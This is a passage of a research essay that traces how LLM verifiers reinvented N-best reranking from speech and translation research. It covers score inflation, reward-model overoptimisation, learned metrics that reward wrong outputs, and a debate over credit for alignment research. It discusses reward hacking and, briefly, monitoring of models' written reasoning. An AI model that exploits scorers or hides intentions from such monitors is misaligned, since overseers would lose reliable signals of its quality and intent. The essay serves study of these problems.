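The usual oracle picks the candidates with the highest BLEU against the human references, and that BLEU is the oracle score. With four references and 1,024 candidates per sentence, the oracle score was 45.3, compared with 31.6 for the system's first choices.

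The other oracle uses separate references for choosing and scoring. It picks candidates using one reference and scores them against the other three, then repeats this with each reference in turn and averages the results. To make the two oracles comparable, the team also scored the usual one against three references at a time. Scores are lower with three references than with four because BLEU has fewer references to match against.

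| Candidates per sentence | Chosen and scored with the same references | Chosen with one reference, scored with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
| 64 | 35.6 | 30.6 |
| 256 | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| 1,024 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| 4,096 | 41.8 | 32.0 |

Human translators scored 35.8 on the same scale. Taken at face value, the middle column means that a perfect reranker needed only 256 candidates from a 2003 translation system to find better-than-human translations.

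Most of that column's rise comes from coincidences of wording. If a list contains two equally good translations, "the ferry leaves at noon" and "the ferry departs at noon", and the reference says "leaves", the oracle gains BLEU points by picking the first. Another reference might well say "departs". With thousands of candidates, the oracle can find many such matches. Och and colleagues compared this selection to asking people for a new translation while showing them the references.

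When the oracle's choices were scored against separate references, the gain was about a third as large for lists of up to 256 candidates and 27% as large for lists of 4,096. So the oracle's own score exaggerated the improvement more when the list was longer.

The right-hand column understates the true ceiling. Its oracle has only one reference to judge by, so it also chooses some translations for chance matches with that reference, and someone who read both languages well could choose better. The highest BLEU score that any reranker could be expected to reach against new references therefore lies between the two columns. For the 1,000-best lists, Och and colleagues put the realistic limit at 35.7 on the four-reference scale, which they thought slightly pessimistic.

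The workshop's gain of 1.6 points closes 12% of the gap to the 45.3 ceiling but 39% of the gap to the 35.7 ceiling, so how successful the workshop looks depends on which ceiling is used.

An upper bound on BLEU, even if correct, does not limit translation quality. Team members checked random samples of sentences for fourteen kinds of error, comparing the oracle's choice with the system's first choice. The results were inconclusive, partly because both versions were often too garbled to analyse, but in many cases the oracle's sentence seemed to have more problems.

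Coverage in mathematics avoids the problem of wording because a program compares numbers. It can still overstate what a verifier could achieve, because a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. In the extreme case of yes-or-no questions, coverage reaches 100% as soon as the samples include both answers, even if the model knows nothing about the question.

### The parser that scored bad English highly

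An obvious way to find grammatical translations is to use a statistical parser, which gives each sentence a probability based on its grammatical structure. The workshop team added this as a feature, and BLEU seemed to get significantly worse. They then compared the parser's average log probabilities for different kinds of text, where a higher number (closer to zero) means a more probable sentence:

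| Text | Average log probability | After correcting for common words |
|---|---|---|
| System's first choice | −147.2 | 17.9 |
| Oracle's choice | −148.5 | 18.4 |
| Human references | −154.9 | 27.7 |

The parser gave ungrammatical machine output a higher probability than human translations. Machine output tends to use common words, which raise the probability of a sentence, while human translators use more words that are rare or absent in the parser's training data. The parser also assigned structure that wasn't there. For example, it labelled part of "China 14 open border cities construction remarkable achievements" a verb phrase, although the string has no verb.

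The team tried to correct for common words by dividing each sentence's probability by the probabilities of its individual words. Human translations then outscored the system's first choice about two-thirds of the time, up from about one-third. But the oracle's choice outscored the system's first choice only 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, and BLEU still did not improve.

A reranker chooses only among machine translations, so it has to distinguish a bad translation from a slightly less bad one. A score that separates human from machine text very well can still be useless for this.

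A different experiment with parse trees failed more badly. A team that included Shankar Kumar tried several gain functions for MBR decoding, one of which counted the grammatical fragments that two parse trees have in common. Choosing translations this way raised the average count from 1,002 to 4,478, but BLEU fell from 31.6 to 29.9, word error rate rose from 62.4% to 68.5%, and the other two error measures also got worse. The count is not adjusted for tree size, so the method may have favoured candidates with large trees full of common fragments.

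### Why scores inflate and why quality falls

In the oracle table, selection exaggerates the improvement, but quality judged by new references keeps rising. In the parse-tree experiment, the score used for selection rises while the other measures get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate these effects in their study of reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. If the score is s above average, the expected quality is above average by

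s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise has twice the variance of the quality, a candidate that scores 6 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better, and the other 4 points are luck. This is regression to the mean. Gao and colleagues call it regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Selection therefore improves quality less than it improves the score, but more candidates still help.

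Quality falls only if the scorer overrates unusual candidates. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model learns to score length, and selection then favours answers far longer than any in the training data, where extra length no longer helps. They call this extremal Goodhart and think it is mainly responsible for the declines they measured.

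The 2021 verifier also lost accuracy when choosing among more than 400 solutions per problem. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that score highly. They had trained the verifier on 100 solutions per problem, far fewer than the largest searches generated.

Wrong solutions that get very high scores can hurt selection even when they are rare. Suppose that 10% of a generator's solutions are correct and get high scores, 0.1% are wrong but get even higher scores, and the rest are wrong and get low scores.

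| Solutions sampled | Coverage | Accuracy of the top-scoring solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 50 | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% |
| 400 | 100% | 67% |
| 3,200 | 100% | 4% |

This verifier would be right on 99.9% of randomly chosen solutions, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. The real verifier was much less accurate, but its performance declined much less steeply, presumably because it made many kinds of errors.

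### Wrong numbers and metric honey pots

Experiments with learned translation metrics show in more detail which bad outputs selection chooses. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 100 samples for each sentence and used COMET to choose the one most similar to the others. One German sentence was about a musician who left his band in 1970, but the chosen translation gave the year as 1980. In most cases where the chosen translation had a wrong number, the majority of the samples had the right one.

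Amrhein and Sennrich checked every mismatched number by hand, since a mismatch such as "3 pm" for "15:00" is not an error. When BLEU was used to choose the output, 4.4% of numbers were wrong, compared with 4.6% for chrF++, a measure based on short sequences of letters and words. The figure was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version, which was trained on more detailed error annotations.

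COMET did not penalise a wrong year enough compared with other faults, although in an earlier test it had mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers. The translations in that test differed only in their numbers, whereas candidates in a real list usually differ in many ways at once.

Retraining COMET on artificial examples of these mistakes helped only partly. In English-to-German translation, the match between numbers in the source and the translation rose from 89.1% to 90.2%, still well below the 95.7% that ordinary beam search achieved.

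Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, had professional translators mark the errors in translations selected from 1,024 samples using BLEURT, another learned metric. A major error counted as 5 points and most minor ones as 1. All the samples came from epsilon sampling at two temperatures, the higher of which gave more varied candidates.

| Translation direction | BLEURT, temperature 1 | BLEURT, temperature 2 | Human error score, temperature 1 | Human error score, temperature 2 | Human error score, beam search |
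|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 78.6 | 79.6 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| English–Chinese | 67.2 | 68.9 | 3.61 | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| German–English | 76.1 | 76.4 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Chinese–English | 70.2 | 70.1 | 3.02 | 3.38 | 3.61 |

The higher temperature improved BLEURT scores in three of the four directions but made translations worse in all four. Freitag and colleagues call this reward over-fitting, and they call outputs that score high without being good "metric honey pots".

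The same data also shows why people kept using the method. Even after selection had passed its best point, the over-fitted translations had fewer errors than those from beam search.

BLEURT also scored a human translation into German at 76.1, below both sets of machine translations, even though the human translation had an error score of 0.55, about half that of the best machine version. As with the BLEU oracle of 2003, selecting outputs by a metric had raised machine translations above human ones on that metric.

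### Where the peak is

Finding the point where selection starts choosing worse outputs requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of outputs, and human ratings are too expensive at that scale. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true quality. They used the gold model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and used the smaller models to choose among as many as 60,000 responses.

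They measured the strength of selection by how far it moves the output away from the generator's usual behaviour. For best-of-N, this distance has an exact formula (as a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions):

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Since it grows with the logarithm of N, going from 10 candidates to 100 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. With d as the square root of this distance, the gold score closely followed

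gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which the score first rises with d, and β determines how quickly that rate falls. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

The number of candidates at which quality peaks is very sensitive to β. If α is 1, for example, the peak falls from about 1,400 candidates to about 12 when β rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A list length that suits one scorer could therefore be far too long for another that looks only slightly worse.

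Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues could not find as neat a rule for the amount of data as for model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They prove that, in a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution, no method of selection can gain more than

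σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the distance allowed from the generator's behaviour, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more candidates can't raise the limit, because the scorer's training data doesn't contain enough information to choose among them.

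More data raises that limit very slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about 24%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best true score that each reward model could reach grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. This fitted the results far better than growth proportional to M or to the square root of M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for that exact formula.

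The practical advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of the relevant data. Because K is roughly the logarithm of N, a scorer trained on more comparisons can handle a much longer list. The theory does not give the exact number, and both studies use a gold model in place of people. Errors in that model, or labels that do not reflect what people want, would add to the problem without appearing in the results.

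### Held-out metrics

To counter inflated oracle scores, the 2003 team selected outputs with one reference and scored them with others. Researchers who select with a learned metric can similarly evaluate the results with a different metric.

This works some of the time. Freitag and colleagues also scored their translations with COMET, which they had not used for selection. COMET's scores matched the human judges' preference for the lower temperature in three of the four directions, but for English–Chinese they were wrong in the same way as BLEURT's.

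Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) point out in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that earlier work had relied on held-out metrics without testing whether they removed the bias. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, chose among them with many metrics, and scored every set of choices with every metric. Selecting with one neural metric usually raised the scores from other neural metrics too, while scores from word-overlap metrics such as BLEU fell.

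In human ratings of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, translations chosen by a single metric were no better overall than those from greedy decoding. This makes it more likely that the neural metrics shared the same faults than that they measured real improvements that BLEU did not. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics may have scored fluent but inaccurate translations too highly.

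This seems to conflict with the 2023 results, where selection with BLEURT beat beam search in every translation direction. However, the 2024 human evaluation did not include selection with BLEURT alone, and its generator was a general-purpose language model whose first output may have left less room for improvement.

Different metrics often learn from similar human ratings and start from similar language models, so they are not fully independent. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that using a metric to filter training data or choose outputs strongly distorted the scores of individual translations, including scores from related metrics that nobody had optimised for. Evaluating with a held-out metric is still better than reusing the one that made the selection, but it does not replace human ratings.

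### Ensembles

If metrics have different faults, a candidate that exploits a fault in one should score badly on the others. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates separately with each metric, then chose the one with the best average rank. Ranks put every metric on the same scale, so one extreme score cannot outweigh the rest.

Selecting with a combination of metrics produced significantly better translations than greedy decoding, according to human raters, while selecting with a single metric did not. The best combination included both neural metrics and word-overlap metrics such as BLEU. BLEU is a poor measure of translation quality, but its score drops when a translation changes a number or omits a name, which may be why it was useful here.

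Ensembles reduce the problem but don't remove it. If every scorer rewards fluency more than accuracy, averaging their scores will not help. Aouad and colleagues cite work that reached the same conclusion about ensembles of reward models. According to its title, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Limiting how hard the system selects

The simplest remedy is a shorter list. Cobbe and colleagues usually used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit and was well below the 400 at which performance peaked.

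Voting among the highest-scoring solutions is another safeguard. In the example with one misleading solution in a thousand, a list of 3,200 contains about three misleading solutions and 320 correct ones. The top-scoring solution is almost certainly wrong, but the correct ones easily win a vote among the top 30.

Another approach is to penalise outputs that the generator considers improbable. In theory, the best trade-off between a score and the distance from the generator's behaviour gives each output y a probability proportional to

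p(y | x) × e^(λ × score)

Taking the logarithm gives log p(y | x) + λ × score, the weighted sum that speech and translation rerankers had used for decades. Those rerankers were therefore already keeping selection close to the generator's own ranking. The 2021 verifier dropped the generator's term, log p(y | x). Restoring it can make selection worse with neural generators, because their most probable output may be an empty string.

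The evidence for a penalty is weaker than the theory suggests. Gao and colleagues added a penalty to reinforcement learning, where the system trains against the reward model instead of choosing from a list. The penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with the weighted probabilities above, and the peak grew with the data in the same way. In these experiments, softer selection helped avoid going past the peak but did little to raise it.

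Restricting the candidates worked better in translation. Excluding tokens with a probability below 0.02 and keeping the temperature at 1 gave the best human ratings in all four directions. In the published examples, every major error from the other sampling methods contained a token below that threshold.

Selection can also use pessimistic methods, which lower a candidate's score when the scorer has little evidence about similar candidates. Aouad and colleagues list these methods alongside ensembles as ways to reduce over-optimisation. But they note that in most such work, researchers take the scorer as given and do not examine how much selection its training data can support.

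### What the older field understood

Speech and translation researchers understood that selecting outputs by a score inflates that score. The 2003 team named the problem, measured it, and built an oracle that largely avoided it. They also warned that tuning on BLEU might mislead their own system. Minimum error rate training had a built-in defence because it retranslated the development sentences after each round.

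Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation saw quality decline several times but did not study it as a general problem. When BBN's switch from lists to lattices lowered accuracy in 1994, the group retuned its weights. When the parser feature failed in 2003, the team blamed a mismatch between the parser's training data and machine output, and proposed retraining the parser. Both were sensible responses to a particular fault. But the 2003 team also suggested that larger lists might bring larger gains, without considering that a reranker might do worse with them.

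Over-optimisation was a less pressing problem in early N-best reranking because the list held the generator's most probable outputs, so even the worst candidates were usually fairly ordinary. The reranker's score also included the generator's probability. The problem became more pressing once researchers combined large random samples with neural scorers that judged outputs without using that probability.

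Translation researchers were also studying this problem. Amrhein and Sennrich, who published in February 2022, eight months before Gao and colleagues, deliberately used selection to expose a metric's faults. Gao and colleagues added a curve showing how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. The formula for that curve held for lists sixty times as long as those they had used to find it.

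## Which verifier ideas were inherited, which reinvented and which new?

A simple, repeatable way to sort the ideas is to look for links to older work. An idea is inherited if a citation or a documented personal connection links the verifier papers to older work that used it. It is reinvented if older work had the same idea but no such link has been found, and new if no earlier equivalent has been found.

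All three labels are provisional. A link to older work shows that researchers could have taken an idea from it, but not that they did. A missing citation doesn't prove that they were unaware of the work either. Cobbe and colleagues certainly knew of Adam, a standard optimisation method, because they trained their models with it, but they didn't cite the paper that introduced it. An idea labelled new may also turn up later in an older paper.

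### What the papers cite

The reference list of the 2021 verifier paper has 29 entries, none older than 2014. Cobbe and colleagues name only two methods as similar to theirs: the story ranker by Nichols and colleagues, and the equation ranker that Shen and colleagues developed at about the same time. They don't mention N-best lists or any earlier reranking of transcripts, translations or parses.

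One of the 29 entries does contain a translation reranking experiment. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) trained recurrent networks to translate English into French. Five of these networks together scored 34.8 BLEU. They also used the five networks to rescore an older statistical system's 1,000-best lists, giving equal weight to the old and new scores. This raised the older system's BLEU from 33.3 to 36.5, their best result. They put the oracle score for the lists at about 45, so rescoring closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the older system and the oracle. Cobbe and colleagues cite the paper only for its type of network, which other researchers had applied to mathematics problems.

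Shen and colleagues cite no reranking research either. They didn't neglect old papers in general, since their reference list goes back to 1964, but its oldest entries are all about solving word problems. At the end of the paper they propose trying their generate-and-rank method on summarisation and translation, although translation researchers had already been generating and ranking candidates for most of two decades.

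Nichols and colleagues cite translation research only for beam search and the transformer. They preferred a ranker to beam search partly because a ranker scores a complete sentence rather than a fragment. Chow and Schwartz saw much the same advantage in N-best lists in 1989.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) come closest to acknowledging the older work. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, they cite minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding by name, including Eikema and Aziz's translation paper, but they list it among other ways of generating text and don't point out that their majority vote is an instance of it. The citation is in the 2023 version of the paper, a year after the first, so it doesn't show what they had read when they developed the method. They cite no work on reranking from before 2020.

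Lightman and colleagues, who trained step-level verifiers at OpenAI, cite the story ranker, the equation ranker and the 2021 verifier together as examples of searching with a learned scorer. Their reference list includes no work from before 2017 and none on rescoring transcripts or translations.

### People who had worked in both fields

Qun Liu, the last author of the equation-ranking paper, had a long career in machine translation and co-authored *genCNN* (2015), which used a neural network to rerank 1,000 English translations of each Chinese sentence. At least one of the equation ranker's authors therefore had first-hand experience of N-best reranking, so its two-stage design counts as inherited.

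The personal connections between earlier reranking work and OpenAI's verifier paper are less direct. Leo Gao co-wrote the story-ranking paper, and Cobbe and colleagues thank him for his feedback. This adds little evidence of inheritance, because they cite the story ranker anyway, and no link between it and older reranking has turned up. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the verifier paper, had helped develop the transformer in 2017, when its main test was translation, but the developers produced their translations with beam search and did not rerank them.

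Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le reranked translations in their 2014 paper. Le later co-wrote the self-consistency paper, and Sutskever co-wrote the step-level paper in 2023. Sutskever worked at OpenAI in 2021, but he was neither an author of the verifier paper nor thanked in it.

Reranking was also familiar to people who worked on neural networks. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) notes that translation researchers had often used neural networks to rescore N-best lists. In *NICT's Neural and Statistical Machine Translation Systems* (2018), a Japanese research institute merged the 100 best translations from a neural system with the 100 best from a statistical one. Reranking the merged list could find a better translation than either system's first choice. *L2RS* (2019) treated rescoring speech recognisers' N-best lists as a learning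 problem. Reranking was thus still in use shortly before OpenAI trained its verifiers, and at least one of the verifier paper's twelve authors had probably come across it.

### The shared ideas one by one

The last column of this table applies the test to OpenAI's verifier and, for voting, to self-consistency as well.

| Idea | Older form | Form in verifier research | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
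| Two-stage selection | A second model rescores an N-best list (1989) | A verifier scores 100 sampled solutions | Inherited, on weak evidence |
| Coverage curves | Share of correct sentences within the top N (1989) | Share of problems solved within N guesses | Reinvented |
| Training on the generator's own errors | Wrong candidates from a recogniser's lists (1992) | Wrong sampled solutions | Reinvented |
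| Ranking losses | List-wise, pairwise and pointwise losses | The same three | Reinvented, or from a common source |
| Predicted correctness | Confidence networks for recognised words (1997) | Probability that a solution is correct | Reinvented, or from a common source |
| Word- or token-level scores | Probability that a word is correct | Probability, after each token, that the final answer will be right | Inherited from reinforcement learning |
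| Voting | Votes between recognisers (1997) and MBR decoding | Self-consistency, and votes among top-scoring solutions | Linked by citation for self-consistency, otherwise reinvented |
| Over-optimisation | Inflated oracle scores (2003) | Accuracy falls beyond 400 solutions | Reinvented, with a new formula in 2022 |

Two-stage selection counts as inherited only because of the citation to Sutskever and colleagues. The details don't suggest direct borrowing, since their 2014 system averaged its own score with the generator's, as rerankers usually did, while the 2021 verifier left the generator's score out.

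The handling of training data is better evidence of reinvention. Researchers who reranked parses and transcripts had learned to produce training candidates with a generator that had not seen those sentences. Neither 2021 paper on mathematics did this. Cobbe and colleagues sampled solutions to the same problems they had used to tune the generator, and Shen and colleagues tuned their network for 50 passes through the data before generating equations for the same problems. Anyone working from the parsing papers would probably have split the data this way.

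Shen and colleagues did arrive at another old precaution, generating new candidates after every pass. Accuracy was 85.4% with this step and 83.1% without it. They suggest that otherwise the ranker would memorise the old wrong equations, and those equations would no longer resemble the generator's current output. Minimum error rate training retranslated the development sentences after each round for a similar reason.

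The most likely source for coverage is research on code generation. Earlier in 2021, OpenAI measured how often at least one of k programs sampled from its Codex model passed a set of tests. Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and Heewoo Jun worked on both that paper and the verifier paper, so they did not need to take the idea from speech recognition.

The test is least useful for losses and predicted probabilities, which are standard tools of statistics and machine learning. Nichols and colleagues used the same softmax loss as the parse rerankers, and Cobbe and colleagues used the same squared error as the 1997 confidence network, but both groups could have learned these from a textbook.

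The 2021 verifier gives each token a score, much as the 1997 network gave each word a confidence. The network estimated whether the word itself was correct, but the verifier predicts whether the whole solution will be, so a correct step that follows a fatal mistake should still get a low score. Cobbe and colleagues compare these predictions to a value function, which in reinforcement learning gives the expected future reward. One of them, John Schulman, was already well known for his work in that field.

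*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) uses this difference by rating unfinished solutions with a scorer trained on final answers. It argues that ordinary reward models may not account for where these solutions are heading.

### Voting and over-optimisation

Wang and colleagues rediscovered a practical lesson about voting. They tried weighting each solution's vote by the probability that the model gave it. On school mathematics problems, with their largest model, the results were:

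| How the votes counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No vote, one solution | 56.5% |
| Weighted by the full probability | 59.9% |
| Weighted by the probability after correcting for length | 74.1% |
| Equal weights | 74.4% |

The probabilities of long texts differ by enormous factors, so weighting votes by the full probability can let one solution outweigh all the others. The vote then does little better than taking a single solution. The length correction makes the weights nearly equal. Speech researchers had met the same problem by 2000, and had to flatten a recogniser's probabilities to make MBR decoding work well.

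Wang and colleagues also found that the more a model's samples agreed, the more likely the answer was to be right, so agreement could serve as a measure of confidence. The 1997 speech network had already used agreement among the candidates on an N-best list as evidence.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues seems to contradict the earlier finding that votes between speech recognisers reduced errors, but it is a poor test of voting between systems. When they combined one answer from their largest model with one from a weaker model, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 36.9%. With only two voters, every disagreement is a tie. With random tie-breaking, expected accuracy is the average of the two models' accuracies, and (56.5% + 17.1%) / 2 is 36.8%.

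Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline beyond 400 samples to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The wording suggests they had in mind adversarial examples, inputs that researchers construct to make a neural network fail, rather than oracle scores in translation. Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the verifier paper, also wrote the 2022 study that gave the formula for over-optimisation, with Leo Gao.

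### What might be new

Five features of verifiers have no obvious counterpart in a 1990s speech recogniser. Most of them have earlier sources all the same.

Verifiers inherited the practice of labelling solutions by their final answers from research on mathematical word problems. Speech researchers had also labelled candidates automatically, but by comparing them with a transcript. In mathematics, solutions with quite different wording can all be right, and a program can tell from the final number. In 2014, Nate Kushman and colleagues trained a system for algebra word problems that could learn from final answers without the equations behind them. Both of the 2021 mathematics papers cite this work, and Kushman later helped write the step-level study by Uesato and colleagues.

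Reasoning in ordinary language also has a precedent that Cobbe and colleagues cite, a 2017 collection of 100,000 algebra problems with written explanations. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter generator to give only the answer, without an explanation, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Training a model to judge such reasoning is more plausibly new. Most of a worked solution is an argument for the answer, so a scorer can assess that argument as well as the answer, whereas in speech recognition and translation the whole output is the answer. The equation ranker came close to this, but an equation shows only the calculation and not the reasons for it.

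People and programs had for years marked individual words in transcripts and translations as right or wrong, but labelling reasoning steps was new. A word can be checked against the recording or the source sentence, whereas a reasoning step has to make sense given the steps before it. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) traces step-level verifiers to the 2022 and 2023 studies, and no earlier reranker trained on the validity of reasoning steps has turned up.

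Newer methods try to get the benefit of step labels without having people label the steps. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers, then finds the first step where the verifier's confidence drops sharply and labels it as the error. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model write its thoughts about a solution before judging it, and rewards only the final verdict. Thoughts that assess the steps accurately tend to lead to the right verdict, so training improves step checking without step labels.

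The use of one pretrained model for both generating and judging text developed more gradually. The networks of Sutskever and colleagues could translate a sentence or rescore another system's translations, but they used the same probabilities for both. In 2020, Nichols and colleagues built their generator and their ranker from the same pretrained model. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI started their verifier from the tuned generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. They suspect that a verifier works better when it has a better model of the text the generator produces. On this evidence the idea was new in 2020, and OpenAI inherited it a year later from the paper by Nichols and colleagues, which it cites.

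Researchers used scores to train generators before language-model verifiers existed. Speech researchers used confidence scores to select training data, and from 2006 translation researchers trained systems directly to reduce expected error. Rewarding a language model with a learned score came from research on human preferences, and Lightman and colleagues cite examples from 2019 onwards. Learned scoring was not new to either field, though people had rarely used it to reward long chains of reasoning.

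Some of the latest work returns to exact checks. As *VeriGate* explains, a reward for the final answer is hard to exploit if the checker is reliable, but it doesn't show which steps helped. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* therefore has a program check each step against rules about the data types each operation accepts and returns. This kind of check is more like the 1990 telephone system that tested card numbers with a check digit than like a learned verifier.

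### New names for old methods

These connections are hard to see partly because the names kept changing. Speech researchers used the term "N-best rescoring", while parsing and translation researchers used "reranking". Nichols and colleagues called their method sample-and-rank, Cobbe and colleagues called theirs verification, and Lightman and colleagues classed both as rejection sampling. In 2023, *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* used "verifier" as another name for a reward model, citing work from 2021 onward, and a reader who followed those citations back would not reach the speech papers.

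Bertsch and colleagues call this terminology drift. They found that the share of computational linguistics papers mentioning MBR decoding by name had fallen well below its peak, even as researchers adopted several methods that follow the same rule. "Self-consistency" began as the name of one voting method but became a general label for MBR decoding with large language models.

Bertsch and colleagues connect this drift in terminology to research on how scientists coin terms. Carolynn Van Dyke argued in 1992 that new terms appear more often in fields where researchers prize novelty, and that computer scientists tend to make them from everyday words. Bertsch and colleagues give "self-consistency" and "range voting" as examples. "Verifier" is another, although theoretical computer scientists had long used it for a procedure that checks a proposed proof. As an example of the practical harm drift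 can do, Bertsch and colleagues mention a 1956 study that attributed the slow use of research on visual distortion during aircraft take-off to differences in terminology.

Bertsch and colleagues also summarise two studies of citations in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers. Marcel Bollmann and Desmond Elliott found in 2020 that the average age of cited papers had fallen significantly between 2010 and 2019. Janvijay Singh and colleagues extended the analysis in 2023, measuring the share of citations that went to papers more than ten years older than the paper citing them. That share rose briefly in the mid-2010s, then fell to its lowest level on record in 2021, the year of the verifier paper. Singh and colleagues suggest that the move to neural methods and the growth of new research areas may explain the decline, and Bertsch and colleagues add changing terminology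 as another possible cause.

The average age of cited papers can fall because a field is growing, even if researchers aren't forgetting old work. If authors cited papers at random from the previous ten years, the average age would be 5.5 years in a field of constant size but about 4.1 years in one that grew by 20% a year. Bollmann and Elliott also found that the rate of citing papers more than 15 years old had stayed fairly stable.

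Forgetting old papers only partly explains the gap in 2021. The reranking papers of 2018 and 2019 were recent, and Shen and colleagues cited 1960s work on word problems. Both Shen and colleagues and Cobbe and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to solve mathematics problems, whereas reranking had developed in other fields.

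## What does the history of reranking imply for crediting alignment research?

Verifiers can count as safety research or as a way of making AI more capable, depending on who describes them. Lightman and colleagues (2023) presented their step-level verifier as an alignment method that also improved accuracy. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) listed verifiers and step-level feedback among techniques that make a model more capable after its main training. It put the advantage of step labels over final-answer labels at about 8%.

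If verifiers came out of alignment research, alignment researchers deserve credit for a useful method, and critics can blame them for speeding up AI. The history of reranking helps test both claims because it shows how much of the method others had already developed.

### The claim for praise

A verifier trained only on final answers can reward bad reasoning, and a model trained to raise the verifier's score may learn to exploit this. Lightman and colleagues argued that training verifiers on step labels is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have checked, which should also make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

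Safer methods sometimes make a system perform worse, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Companies competing to release the best model may be unwilling to accept that loss. The step-level verifier chose correct solutions more often than the one trained on final answers, so Lightman and colleagues called its alignment tax negative. They hoped this would encourage companies to adopt the method.

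Their experiments tested the accuracy claim but not the safety claim. They never trained the generator against the verifier's scores, so they could not observe whether step rewards make a model's reasoning more honest or readable. They also said it was unknown how well the results would carry over beyond mathematics.

OpenAI has since tried not to supervise its models' reasoning directly. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's main bet for checking alignment has been to monitor what its models write while they reason. If training rewards only the outcome, a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of that text. Pachocki says, however, that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less.

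This conflicts with the 2023 argument about training, but one could still use a step-level verifier to choose among finished solutions, since choosing alone doesn't change the generator.

Pachocki also describes progress on alignment as "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model to predict people's preferences and then trains a language model to score well on it. He praises RLHF as key to the early AI assistants.

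### The claim for blame

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, tells a similar history as a criticism. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI capabilities over the past decade. His main examples are RLHF, the scaling up of language models, and WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions. These led to ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into AI.

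Ngo argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intended should not be trusted with great power, though he is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.

None of those main examples is a verifier, but one of Ngo's predictions applies to verifiers. Scalable oversight is research on how people can judge AI work that is hard to check. He expects most research on grading such work to produce useful training data for current models, but not methods good enough to oversee much more capable ones.

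Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, agreed in a comment that alignment work had often made AI more commercially valuable. He thought this was basically inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He wanted a careful account of the benefits before accepting that the work had done more harm than good.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI and defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would increasingly have adopted it anyway. One critic replied that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had the effect of about $10 billion in extra AI investment. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

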